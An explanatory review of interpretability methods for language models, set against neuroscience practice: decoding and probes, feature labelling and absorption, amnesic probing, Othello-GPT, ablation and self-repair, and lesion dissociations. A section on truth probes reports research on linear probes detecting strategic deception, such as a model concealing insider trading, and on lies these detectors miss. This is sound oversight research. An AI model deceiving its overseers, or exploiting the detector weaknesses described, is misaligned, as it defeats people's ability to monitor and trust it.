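Decoding trains a classifier on the pattern of activity across many voxels, and can often distinguish mental states that a region's average activity cannot. Researchers can test the classifier on new scans to measure its error rate, instead of relying on an informal reading of earlier papers. In one well-known experiment, people looked at stripes tilted one way or the other, then at both sets overlaid while attending to only one. Classifiers can detect which part of such an ambiguous image a person is attending to.

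The error rate applies only to the alternatives in the study. Lieberman and Eisenberger themselves pointed out that a classifier separating pain from no pain in the cingulate cannot show whether pain describes the region better than working memory does, because it was never used to distinguish pain from working memory.

Decoding also does not establish what the region does. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, distinguishes predictive from functional reverse inference. A predictive inference needs only a reliable sign, just as a doctor can use a blood test to diagnose diabetes without assuming the measured substance causes it. A functional inference also claims that the region carries out the process. If region A carries out the process and always activates region B, a classifier may do equally well on either region, but the functional claim is true only of A.

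In *What Decoding Can't Do*, a shorter version of the argument, Weiskopf cites a study that decoded reinforcement (whether people had just won or lost) from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. It is hard to believe that all of these voxels have the function of processing reinforcement. Researchers also can't simply identify the responsible voxels from the classifier's weights, because its settings affect which voxels get large weights, and the most accurate settings can produce maps that make little biological sense. Probes in neural networks have the same weakness when used as evidence of function.

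### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Interpretability researchers commonly name a neuron or feature after the ten or twenty passages on which it is most active. If those passages all mention rivers, researchers call it the "river" feature. This is reverse inference from a collection of texts rather than experiments. Bayes' rule applies in the same way, with X meaning that a passage is about rivers and Z meaning that the feature is active.

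The passages that most activate a neuron can mislead because they come from one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, used several datasets to collect the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT. For one neuron, the top sentences from two datasets each shared an obvious theme, but the theme differed between datasets. Anyone who had looked at only one dataset would have confidently named the neuron after that dataset's theme. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons.

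Part of Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to both river names and football scores. In a collection of travel guides, its top twenty passages will all be about rivers, and P(river | active) will be close to 1. That value is correct for the travel guides, but they contain no football scores, so they can't show how often the neuron is active without a river. Neurosynth has a similar gap for any mental process that researchers rarely study in scanners. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing a proposed label on several datasets, and Vilas and colleagues cite their result as a warning about untested assumptions.

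A label that fails on a second dataset can still be useful. If the neuron does respond to rivers, but only in one kind of text, the claim is narrowed to that kind of text. If its responses to rivers and football scores have something else in common, such as capitalised names followed by numbers, the claim is reinterpreted.

### Features that miss their own cases

Reading the top passages shows whether a label fits when the feature is active. It doesn't show whether the feature is active whenever the label fits. These are separate quantities, called precision and recall:

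precision = P(label fits | feature active)

recall = P(feature active | label fits)

Take a feature labelled "word starts with S", and an invented sample of 10,000 words.

| | Starts with S | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Feature silent | 600 | 9,190 | 9,790 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Precision is 200 / 210, or 95%. A researcher who reads twenty active examples will probably find at most one exception and accept the label. Recall is 200 / 800, or 25%, so the feature misses three quarters of the words it supposedly detects.

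The feature's activity is therefore much stronger evidence than its inactivity. When the feature is active, the probability that the word starts with S rises from 8% to 95%, a Bayes factor of about 230. When it is inactive, the probability falls only to 6.1%. By the same measures, Broca's area in Poldrack's table has a precision of 45% and a recall of 19% for language.

Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested sparse autoencoder features on first letters because anyone can check the right answer. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not activate on certain words that start with S, such as "short". A more specific feature activated on those words and also carried the information about the first letter. The researchers call this "feature absorption".

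The cause is the penalty on total activity in the autoencoder's training objective. Suppose that the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, s for "starts with S" and w for the word itself. With one feature for each direction, both are active at strength 1:

1·s + 1·w, total activity 2

The autoencoder can instead learn a feature for "short" that points halfway between the two directions, (s + w)/√2. That feature alone then gives

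√2 · (s + w)/√2 = s + w, total activity √2 ≈ 1.41

Merging them lowers the penalty by 29% and keeps the reconstruction perfect, because "short" always starts with S. The general feature stays in the dictionary for other words but does not activate on this one. Merging can lower the penalty in the same way whenever one concept implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog", so a "dog" feature may well not activate on poodles.

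Absorption is hard to notice from the top examples, because the missing cases are by definition not among them. To find it, a researcher has to start from the concept, gather texts to which it applies, and look for the ones on which the feature is silent. (Training a second dictionary on the same model can also produce different features, which is a separate difficulty.)

### Scoring automatic labels

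A dictionary can contain millions of features, far too many for people to read through, so researchers have language models write the labels. One model receives passages on which a feature was active and describes what they have in common. Researchers score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on passages that weren't used to write it. In one common test, another model receives the description and a mixture of passages, and picks out those on which the feature should be active.

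Such a score catches labels that are plainly wrong, but it can hide very low recall. Suppose the test uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages, and the description fits 90% of the active ones and 10% of the inactive ones. The score is 90%. Now suppose that in ordinary text the feature is active on one passage in a thousand. Out of 100,000 passages, the description fits 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones. The feature is thus active on only

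90 / (90 + 9,990) ≈ 0.9%

of the passages that its label describes. A label such as "sports" could easily get this result if the feature really responds to penalty shoot-outs. The even split does the same thing as Neurosynth's 50% prior: it makes comparison easier and conceals how rare the thing is. Testing on passages in their natural proportions would expose the problem, though it takes many more passages, as would choosing inactive passages that resemble the active ones.

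Joshi and colleagues also object that scores can be high even on random structure, so they need to be compared with a null model, just as a probe's accuracy does. They classify these scores as evidence of association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, because a description can perfectly predict when a feature is active without showing how the feature affects the model's output.

A feature labelled "plural subject" might be active on every plural subject yet have no effect on the verb. To test whether it affects agreement, a researcher has to raise or lower its activity and see whether the relative probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" change.

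## Information that can be read out but is not used

A classifier can decode information that has no effect on what a brain or network does. Suppose a network's activations are two numbers, a for whether the subject is plural and b for whether the sentence is in the past tense, and the next layer computes 3a. The value of b makes no difference to the output. The classifier can still read the tense perfectly, because it learns its own weights and can use b alone. Hu and colleagues distinguish the total information that someone could decode from the part that later stages do decode. To measure that part, researchers have to change the activity or relate it to behaviour.

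### Decision signals in area LIP

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared two areas of the monkey brain. The monkeys watched a moving pattern and reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing while the monkey watches, and their firing changes faster when the motion is stronger, as a running total of the evidence would.

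The researchers measured each neuron's choice probability, which is how well its firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. Chance level is 0.5. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT, so anyone using a decoder to locate the decision would have picked LIP.

Katz and colleagues then silenced each area with the drug muscimol. Silencing MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP cut it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. The drug had worked in LIP. Electrodes showed that the neurons had gone quiet, and in a separate task with no right answer, the monkeys chose targets on the affected side less often. The researchers suggested that LIP's decision signals might be feedback from other areas or a result of the monkeys' long training.

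Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, looked separately at the first 100 trials, and found a large effect. In sessions with a clear initial bias, monkeys got about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on the affected side, and 80 to 100% when it was on the other side. The bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent, and it was weaker in later sessions, presumably because other neurons had taken over. Katz and colleagues had looked for such compensation and found none, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier study silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which would make the effect smaller and the recovery faster.

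A bias against one side could come from neglecting that side of space, so it doesn't prove that LIP adds up evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues also found no consistent loss of sensitivity. They argue that LIP in the other hemisphere carries evidence for both choices, so silencing LIP in one hemisphere should mainly cause a bias. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) also cites inactivation experiments by David Freedman's group in which LIP had a causal role in evaluating what the monkey saw.

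Later work has not overturned the recordings from LIP. Monkeys soon manage without much of LIP when it is inactivated, which narrowed the claim that it computes the decision, but later experiments showed that the claim that it makes no difference was also too broad. Researchers have since started to combine recording with inactivation. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) compares choice probabilities before and after inactivation to separate the causal part of a decision signal from the rest.

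### Decodable patterns and reaction times

Researchers can rarely silence part of a human brain, so they have looked instead for a link between decoding and behaviour. *Decoding the Brain*, a philosophical critique of decoding, describes an early test by Williams and colleagues. They reasoned that if people use a pattern of brain activity to recognise shapes, a classifier should decode the shapes from it better on trials where people answer correctly. Their result was one of the first signs that people do not use all the information a classifier can decode.

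*Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) used reaction times to test whether the brain uses the information a classifier can decode. A classifier that separates animate from inanimate objects draws a boundary through the space of brain activity patterns, and objects whose patterns lie near that boundary are hard to classify. If the brain sorts objects using the same information, people should be slow to sort those objects. The researchers trained classifiers on small groups of neighbouring voxels throughout the scanned volume, and had other volunteers sort the same pictures online as fast as they could.

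| Distinction | Voxels where a classifier could decode it | Voxels that also predicted reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first experiment | 11,745 | 6,410, for animate objects only |
| Animate or inanimate, second experiment | 8,824 | 2,015, for animate objects only |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226, for faces only |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

The share of voxels that predicted reaction times rose along the pathway from early visual areas to the underside of the temporal lobe. This fits with the later areas being more useful for recognising objects.

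No voxel predicted how long people took to tell humans from animals, although some part of the brain must hold the information they use to do it. A missing correlation with reaction time therefore doesn't show that the brain ignores a pattern. Finding a correlation doesn't prove that the brain uses the pattern either, since a by-product of the decision could vary in the same way. Grootswagers and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not establish a causal link, but it does narrow down the places for researchers to test.

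### Control tasks

A probe may also have learned the task by itself, as it did with the random BERT. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb and "ran" always a comma. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

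| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are equally accurate, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so researchers can infer little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

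Control tasks measure how much the probe itself could add, whereas the random networks described earlier measure how much the trained network adds.

Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on the control task. That made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a good score on random labels must come entirely from the probe, because the labels depend on the word's identity, which the activations contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalizes complex probes without hand-tuning.

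Control tasks changed how researchers report probes. Barez and colleagues include them in their survey, and researchers have adapted them to new problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

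High selectivity still says nothing about use. In the example with a and b, the probe for tense would be perfectly selective.

### Properties that the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) designed a test in which they knew that a property was of no use to the network. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help. They then probed the models for tense on sentences in which it did vary.

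The probes were right about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For one simple model, they were right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the same model was trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses. Training on a task where tense might matter made practically no difference to the probes' accuracy.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to 61–64%, which is still above chance. Accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

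They also tried an artificial task, in which a model had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The inserted letter had no bearing on the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller models retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less capacity.

This experiment refuted the common argument that a model must use whatever it encodes because it would not encode something it didn't need. It also gave researchers another baseline, a model trained on data where the property is useless. The models were small and older than the transformer, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current models, but the conclusion does not depend on them.

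### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly, by deleting a property from BERT's activations and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the direction it relied on. For a direction w of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

A second probe can often find the same property along another direction, so the researchers kept training probes and deleting the directions they found until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting directions damages the network regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

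Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
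| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries with about 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not lower the model's own accuracy. Part of speech clearly mattered, because removing it lowered the model's accuracy by about 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with importance, although six is a small sample.

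Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but their evidence for this is weaker. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second version of the experiment, BERT could not see the word it had to predict, which is closer to how Google trained it. It then got 4.67% of words correct whether grammatical relations or random directions were removed, which by the paper's own criterion is no evidence of use. Removing phrase boundaries in this version lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so the finding that BERT ignores them is true mainly when the word is visible.

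The method deletes only what a linear probe can find and tests only the layers after the deletion. An earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. Researchers also sometimes remove just one direction instead of repeating the process. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this doesn't test whether the information is necessary. If performance doesn't drop, the model may be reading the same property from a remaining direction.

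Amnesic probing made it normal to follow a probe with an intervention. Much of the work on Othello-GPT has this form.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs, and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "C4", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. They also trained it without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on normal games. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

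Researchers probed a model's activations for whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on a random network. Small neural networks used as probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a random network. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but in a nonlinear form. To test whether the model used this representation, they adjusted the activations until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions then mostly fitted the altered board.

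Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% with the old ones.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

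c = m × t

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of m and t, but not their product. If all four combinations of m and t are equally common, neither m nor t alone gives any information about c. The nonlinear probe had been multiplying m and t itself.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. Without an edit, the model's predictions contained 2.72 errors on average when judged against the altered board. Adding the vector reduced this to 0.10, about as good as the 0.12 from the more complicated nonlinear method. This outcome is classed as "reinterpreted" because linear probes for black and white do fail, as Li and colleagues reported, but they fail because of the choice of labels. A probe with better labels led to the new interpretation, and the intervention confirmed that the directions it found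 affect the model's predictions.

The broader claim, that the model uses a representation of the board, has held up with some limits. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) supports it with other methods. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the model often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. It may be using shortcuts, because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Editing the board representation still changed the model's moves, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the shortcuts don't replace the representation entirely.

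Whether a model uses the information that can be read from it can also depend on the model's size. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer model played legal moves about 95% of the time, and that a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger models. But the one-layer model did not use that information to choose its moves, while a four-layer model did.

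It is less clear how the model works out the board. A person would update the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't carry out as many as 60 updates in a row. Researchers who went through individual neurons in 2024 found many local rules instead. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The model applies this rule only to those squares. The rule is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the result.

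Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and the researchers found a matching neuron for about three quarters of them in just three of the layers. They thought the model was most likely a collection of independent rules of thumb, but they could not rule out that it also uses a general algorithm.

These rules are compatible with the claim about the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes a model that updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves, and the local rules would explain how it does both. But the rules narrow what "world model" can mean here. *Case Studies*, a set of assessments of well-known interpretability claims, rates the evidence for the board as "causally suggestive" and objects that "world model" implies more than a board that a linear probe can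 read.

### Truth probes

With Othello, researchers can always check a probe against the real board. It is much harder to check what a language model "believes", and a probe for that would be valuable, since it might reveal when a model is lying. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find one without telling the probe which statements were true. They took a question, made one version answered "yes" and another answered "no", and trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimised

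[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Across six models and ten datasets, the resulting probe was 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise the formula perfectly while tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, not just truth. They added "banana" to some questions and "shed" to others. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every banana question, and the reverse for every shed question, makes both terms zero. In their experiments, the method often learned to distinguish banana questions from shed questions. When they inserted the opinion of a character called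 Alice, it often learned to track her opinion.

Burns and colleagues' claim therefore counts as "non-unique". Their accuracy figures still hold, but the method cannot distinguish knowledge from other properties that fit the formula equally well. The proof established this, and adding distracting words showed that the confusion occurs in practice.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a simpler failure. They tested this method and another that trains probes on labelled true and false statements. Probes that did well on ordinary statements often failed when the researchers inserted "not", which narrowed the claim for the labelled probes. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, offered an explanation. They found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that reverses for negated statements, so a probe trained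 only on ordinary statements can easily learn a mixture of the two. Training on both kinds of statement largely fixes this.

More recent work has trained probes to detect deception rather than truth. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and tested them on situations such as the model concealing insider trading. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the best probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

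As with the feature labels, most of the probe's alarms could still be false if deception is rare. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, over 90% of them would be. The researchers called the probe's performance promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) then assembled a wider range of lies from four open models in *Liars' Bench*. The detectors they tested, including a probe, consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. These are the lies for which looking inside the model would be most useful. The claim that probes can detect deception is therefore limited to the kinds of lie on which they have succeeded.

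## Lesions, ablations and double dissociations

If brain damage ruins one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists infer that separate processes support the two. They call this pattern a single dissociation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites patients with severe aphasia who had lost much of their grammar but could still solve nested expressions such as (2 + 3) × 4. A single dissociation is weak evidence on its own, because one task may be harder than the other.

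### When one task is just harder

Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource, such as attention. The easy task needs 40 units of it for a perfect score and the hard task needs 80. If a task gets less than it needs, its score falls in proportion.

| Person | Resource left | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Patient A | 60 | 100% | 75% |
| Patient B | 40 | 100% | 50% |
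| Patient C | 20 | 50% | 25% |

Patient B does one task perfectly but has lost half of their ability at the other. The tasks differ only in how much of the resource they need, though the result looks like a clear dissociation.

In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked for a second lesion with the opposite effect, and named the combination a double dissociation. No amount of damage in the table gives a score of 50% on the easy task and 90% on the hard one. If a Patient D has those scores, the shared resource cannot explain both B and D, because both scores rise with the amount of resource left, so whoever has more of it must do at least as well on both tasks.

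Patient B therefore has to do better than patient D on one task and worse on the other. Tim Shallice made this point in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). Having different best tasks is not enough. If one patient scores 90% on reading and 80% on naming, and another scores 30% and 40%, the second may just have worse damage.

Even a crossover double dissociation supports separate processes only if we assume that the damage removed part of the system without changing how the rest works, and that the two patients' brains were organised alike beforehand. Researchers can make both lesions in the same language model, so only the first assumption is a problem for them.

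### Double dissociations without separate modules

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that a crossover rules out a single shared quantity only if more of that quantity helps both tasks. For example, a memory test might ask people to recognise old words and reject new ones. Someone who says "old" readily might get 90% of the old words and 60% of the new ones right, while a more cautious person gets 60% of the old words and 90% of the new ones right. Their scores cross, although they differ only in how readily they say "old".

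Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a stricter pattern, reversed association, in which two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. No single quantity can produce this pattern if each score always rises, or always falls, as the quantity increases. In 2003 they argued more generally that dissociations do not establish separate processes. One difficulty is that a normal score on the spared task can't prove that the damage had no effect on that task.

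In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, David Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation by damaging an artificial neural network that he and Shallice had built earlier. The network read words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from spelling to a rough meaning, and another formed a loop that cleaned up that meaning. Damage to the first set impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to the loop did the opposite. Every word used both sets, but concrete words had more features of meaning in the network, so they relied more on the loop and were impaired more when it was severely damaged. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have inferred separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

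Max Coltheart and Martin Davies replied to such criticisms in 2003 that no experiment proves a theory, and that double dissociations are no worse in this respect than other data. In their view, a dissociation supports whichever theory explains it best, and critics should offer a rival theory that explains the same patients' results. Plaut's network offers such a rival for abstract and concrete words, but it does not explain why aphasic patients can still calculate. Its dissociation was still informative, because the lesions correctly showed that the two sets of connections had different functions, although the choice of word lists suggested the wrong descriptions of those functions.

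### Lesions that damage more than their target

In decades of studies, monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex, the area just above the eyes, had been removed were slow to notice when a reward had moved from one object to another, and were unusually calm around snakes. Surgeons had removed the area by suction, which can also cut nerve fibres that only pass through or near it. Peter Rudebeck and colleagues (2013) instead injected a toxin that kills cells but spares these fibres. Their monkeys noticed the changes and reacted to snakes normally, but had trouble with a third task, which required them to avoid a food after eating their fill of it.

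Rudebeck and colleagues concluded that cut fibres had caused the first two deficits. The evidence that this cortex is needed for those two abilities was therefore an artefact of the surgery, at least in macaques, but the claim that it updates the value of a reward was not overturned. Bassett and Bertolero (2019), in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, illustrate the general mistake with a dirt bike, whose rear wheel stops turning when the chain breaks even though the chain does not generate the force.

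Silencing a brain region temporarily can also have different effects from damaging it permanently. Otchy and colleagues (2015) briefly silenced Nif, a small brain region in zebra finches, and disrupted the birds' songs. After permanent lesions of Nif, the songs recovered within days. In rats, temporarily silencing motor cortex disrupted a learned movement, but the movement recovered after permanent damage. The researchers traced the effect in finches to HVC, a region downstream of Nif that controls song. Losing input from Nif disrupted HVC's activity, and the songs recovered as that activity returned to normal.

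A recovery curve alone cannot show which measurement to trust. When monkeys recovered from the silencing of area LIP, Jeurissen and colleagues inferred that other neurons had taken over its function. In the finches, recovery meant that a side effect had worn off, and the recordings from HVC make this explanation convincing.

### What to put in place of an ablated part

A researcher who ablates part of a network has to put some value in its place, and the choice of value can cause a similar side effect. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 6 when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular. These are three common ways to ablate it on a sentence with a plural subject.

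| Method | Value inserted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −6 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | −1 |
| Resample ablation, with a singular sentence | 4 | −2 |

Only the difference between 4 and 6 carries information about number, but the later layers learned during training to work with an input near 5. Setting it to zero may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to number. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a drop in performance after zero ablation could come from either the lost information or this kind of disruption. Mean ablation is gentler, although the average can also be a value that the model never produces, as it is here. Resample ablation inserts a value from a real input, which makes it a form of activation patching.

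Resampling from a singular sentence has twice the effect of inserting the mean because it supplies the wrong grammatical number instead of none. Similarly, in pythia-1b, patching in the agreement head's output from the sentence with the opposite number lowered the agreement gap about twice as much as inserting its average output did. Comparing two papers' ablation results therefore requires knowing what each team inserted. The choice even changes how well a much-studied GPT-2 circuit for completing names seems to work.

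### Self-repair

Networks can also compensate for an ablation while processing a single input. McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated individual attention layers in a language model and found that a later layer often compensated for part of the effect. They named this the Hydra effect.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the model's score for the right answer. When a researcher ablates it, later components add 1.4 more than before, so the score falls by only 0.6. The ablation therefore understates the head's normal contribution by 70%. The head is dispensable in the sense that the model copes without it, but it still contributed the full 2.0 in the intact model.

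Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair across several families of models, ablating individual heads on ordinary text. They found it widely, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes it even overshot. Some of it came from small groups of neurons, and some from the rescaling step just before the model's prediction, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. If the ablated head supplied 2 of a total score of 10, and removing it shrinks the stream by 5%, the remaining 8 becomes

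8 / 0.95 ≈ 8.4

so the rescaling has replaced about a fifth of what the head supplied. Rushing and Nanda found that it could replace up to about 30%. No component has taken over the head's job in this case, because everything else has just become slightly larger.

Researchers can look for backups by ablating several parts together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor planning area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Each side could evidently restore the other's activity, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

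### Lesioning a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried lesions on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, and treated three video games as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

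Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these removals stopped only Donkey Kong and others stopped only Space Invaders, which is a textbook double dissociation.

The chip's transistors make up simple circuits for operations such as adding two bits, and every game is built from these operations. Losing one transistor might affect only Donkey Kong because only that game needs a particular operation while starting. It would be a mistake to call this a Donkey Kong transistor, because its job is to help carry out that operation. More precise lesions could not have prevented this mistake, since the experiment had no noise, no side effects on passing fibres and no self-repair, and it correctly showed which transistors each game needed.

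As with the chip, researchers can lesion any part of the language models in the following experiments and repeat the test exactly. But nobody has a wiring diagram that shows what the models' parts are for.

### Looking for a language network

Brain imaging shows that a set of regions responds much more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and only weakly to arithmetic or computer code. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, made the same comparison between sentences and made-up words in 18 language models. They gave each model 240 of each and ranked its units by how much more active they were for sentences. A unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a layer, and Llama-3-8B has 131,072 of them across all its layers.

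They then set the top units to zero in ten models. Removing 0.125% of the units caused a large drop on tests of language (an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). With 1% removed, models could no longer finish "The quick brown fox", but they still finished it correctly after losing the same number of random units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a dissociation between language and thought. A model without its language units cannot understand a question, so it fails every task posed in words. Researchers can still test an aphasic patient with sums written in digits.

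Hanna and colleagues have a different objection. They suspect that the contrast picked out some of the few units in these models whose activations are up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Disturbing such units wrecks a model's performance on everything. One weakness of this explanation is that AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t-values, which do not change if all of a unit's activations are 20 times larger. The unusual units could still have been selected for another reason, and a small random sample would contain few of them. A fairer control would remove units with equally large activations that respond no more to sentences than to non-words.

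AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for hard reasoning and for theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe. Ablation suggested specialised units for reasoning in three of the ten models tested, and for theory of mind in four of ten. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the search in 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. The search for theory-of-mind units compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and the search for reasoning units compared hard sums with easy ones.

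Removing the top 1% of units did no more damage than removing random units or the least active ones. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the top 1%. On all three tests of theory of mind, removing the arithmetic units did more damage than removing the theory-of-mind units. Jamaa and colleagues attribute these results partly to the narrow choice of texts, so another method may still find specialised units.

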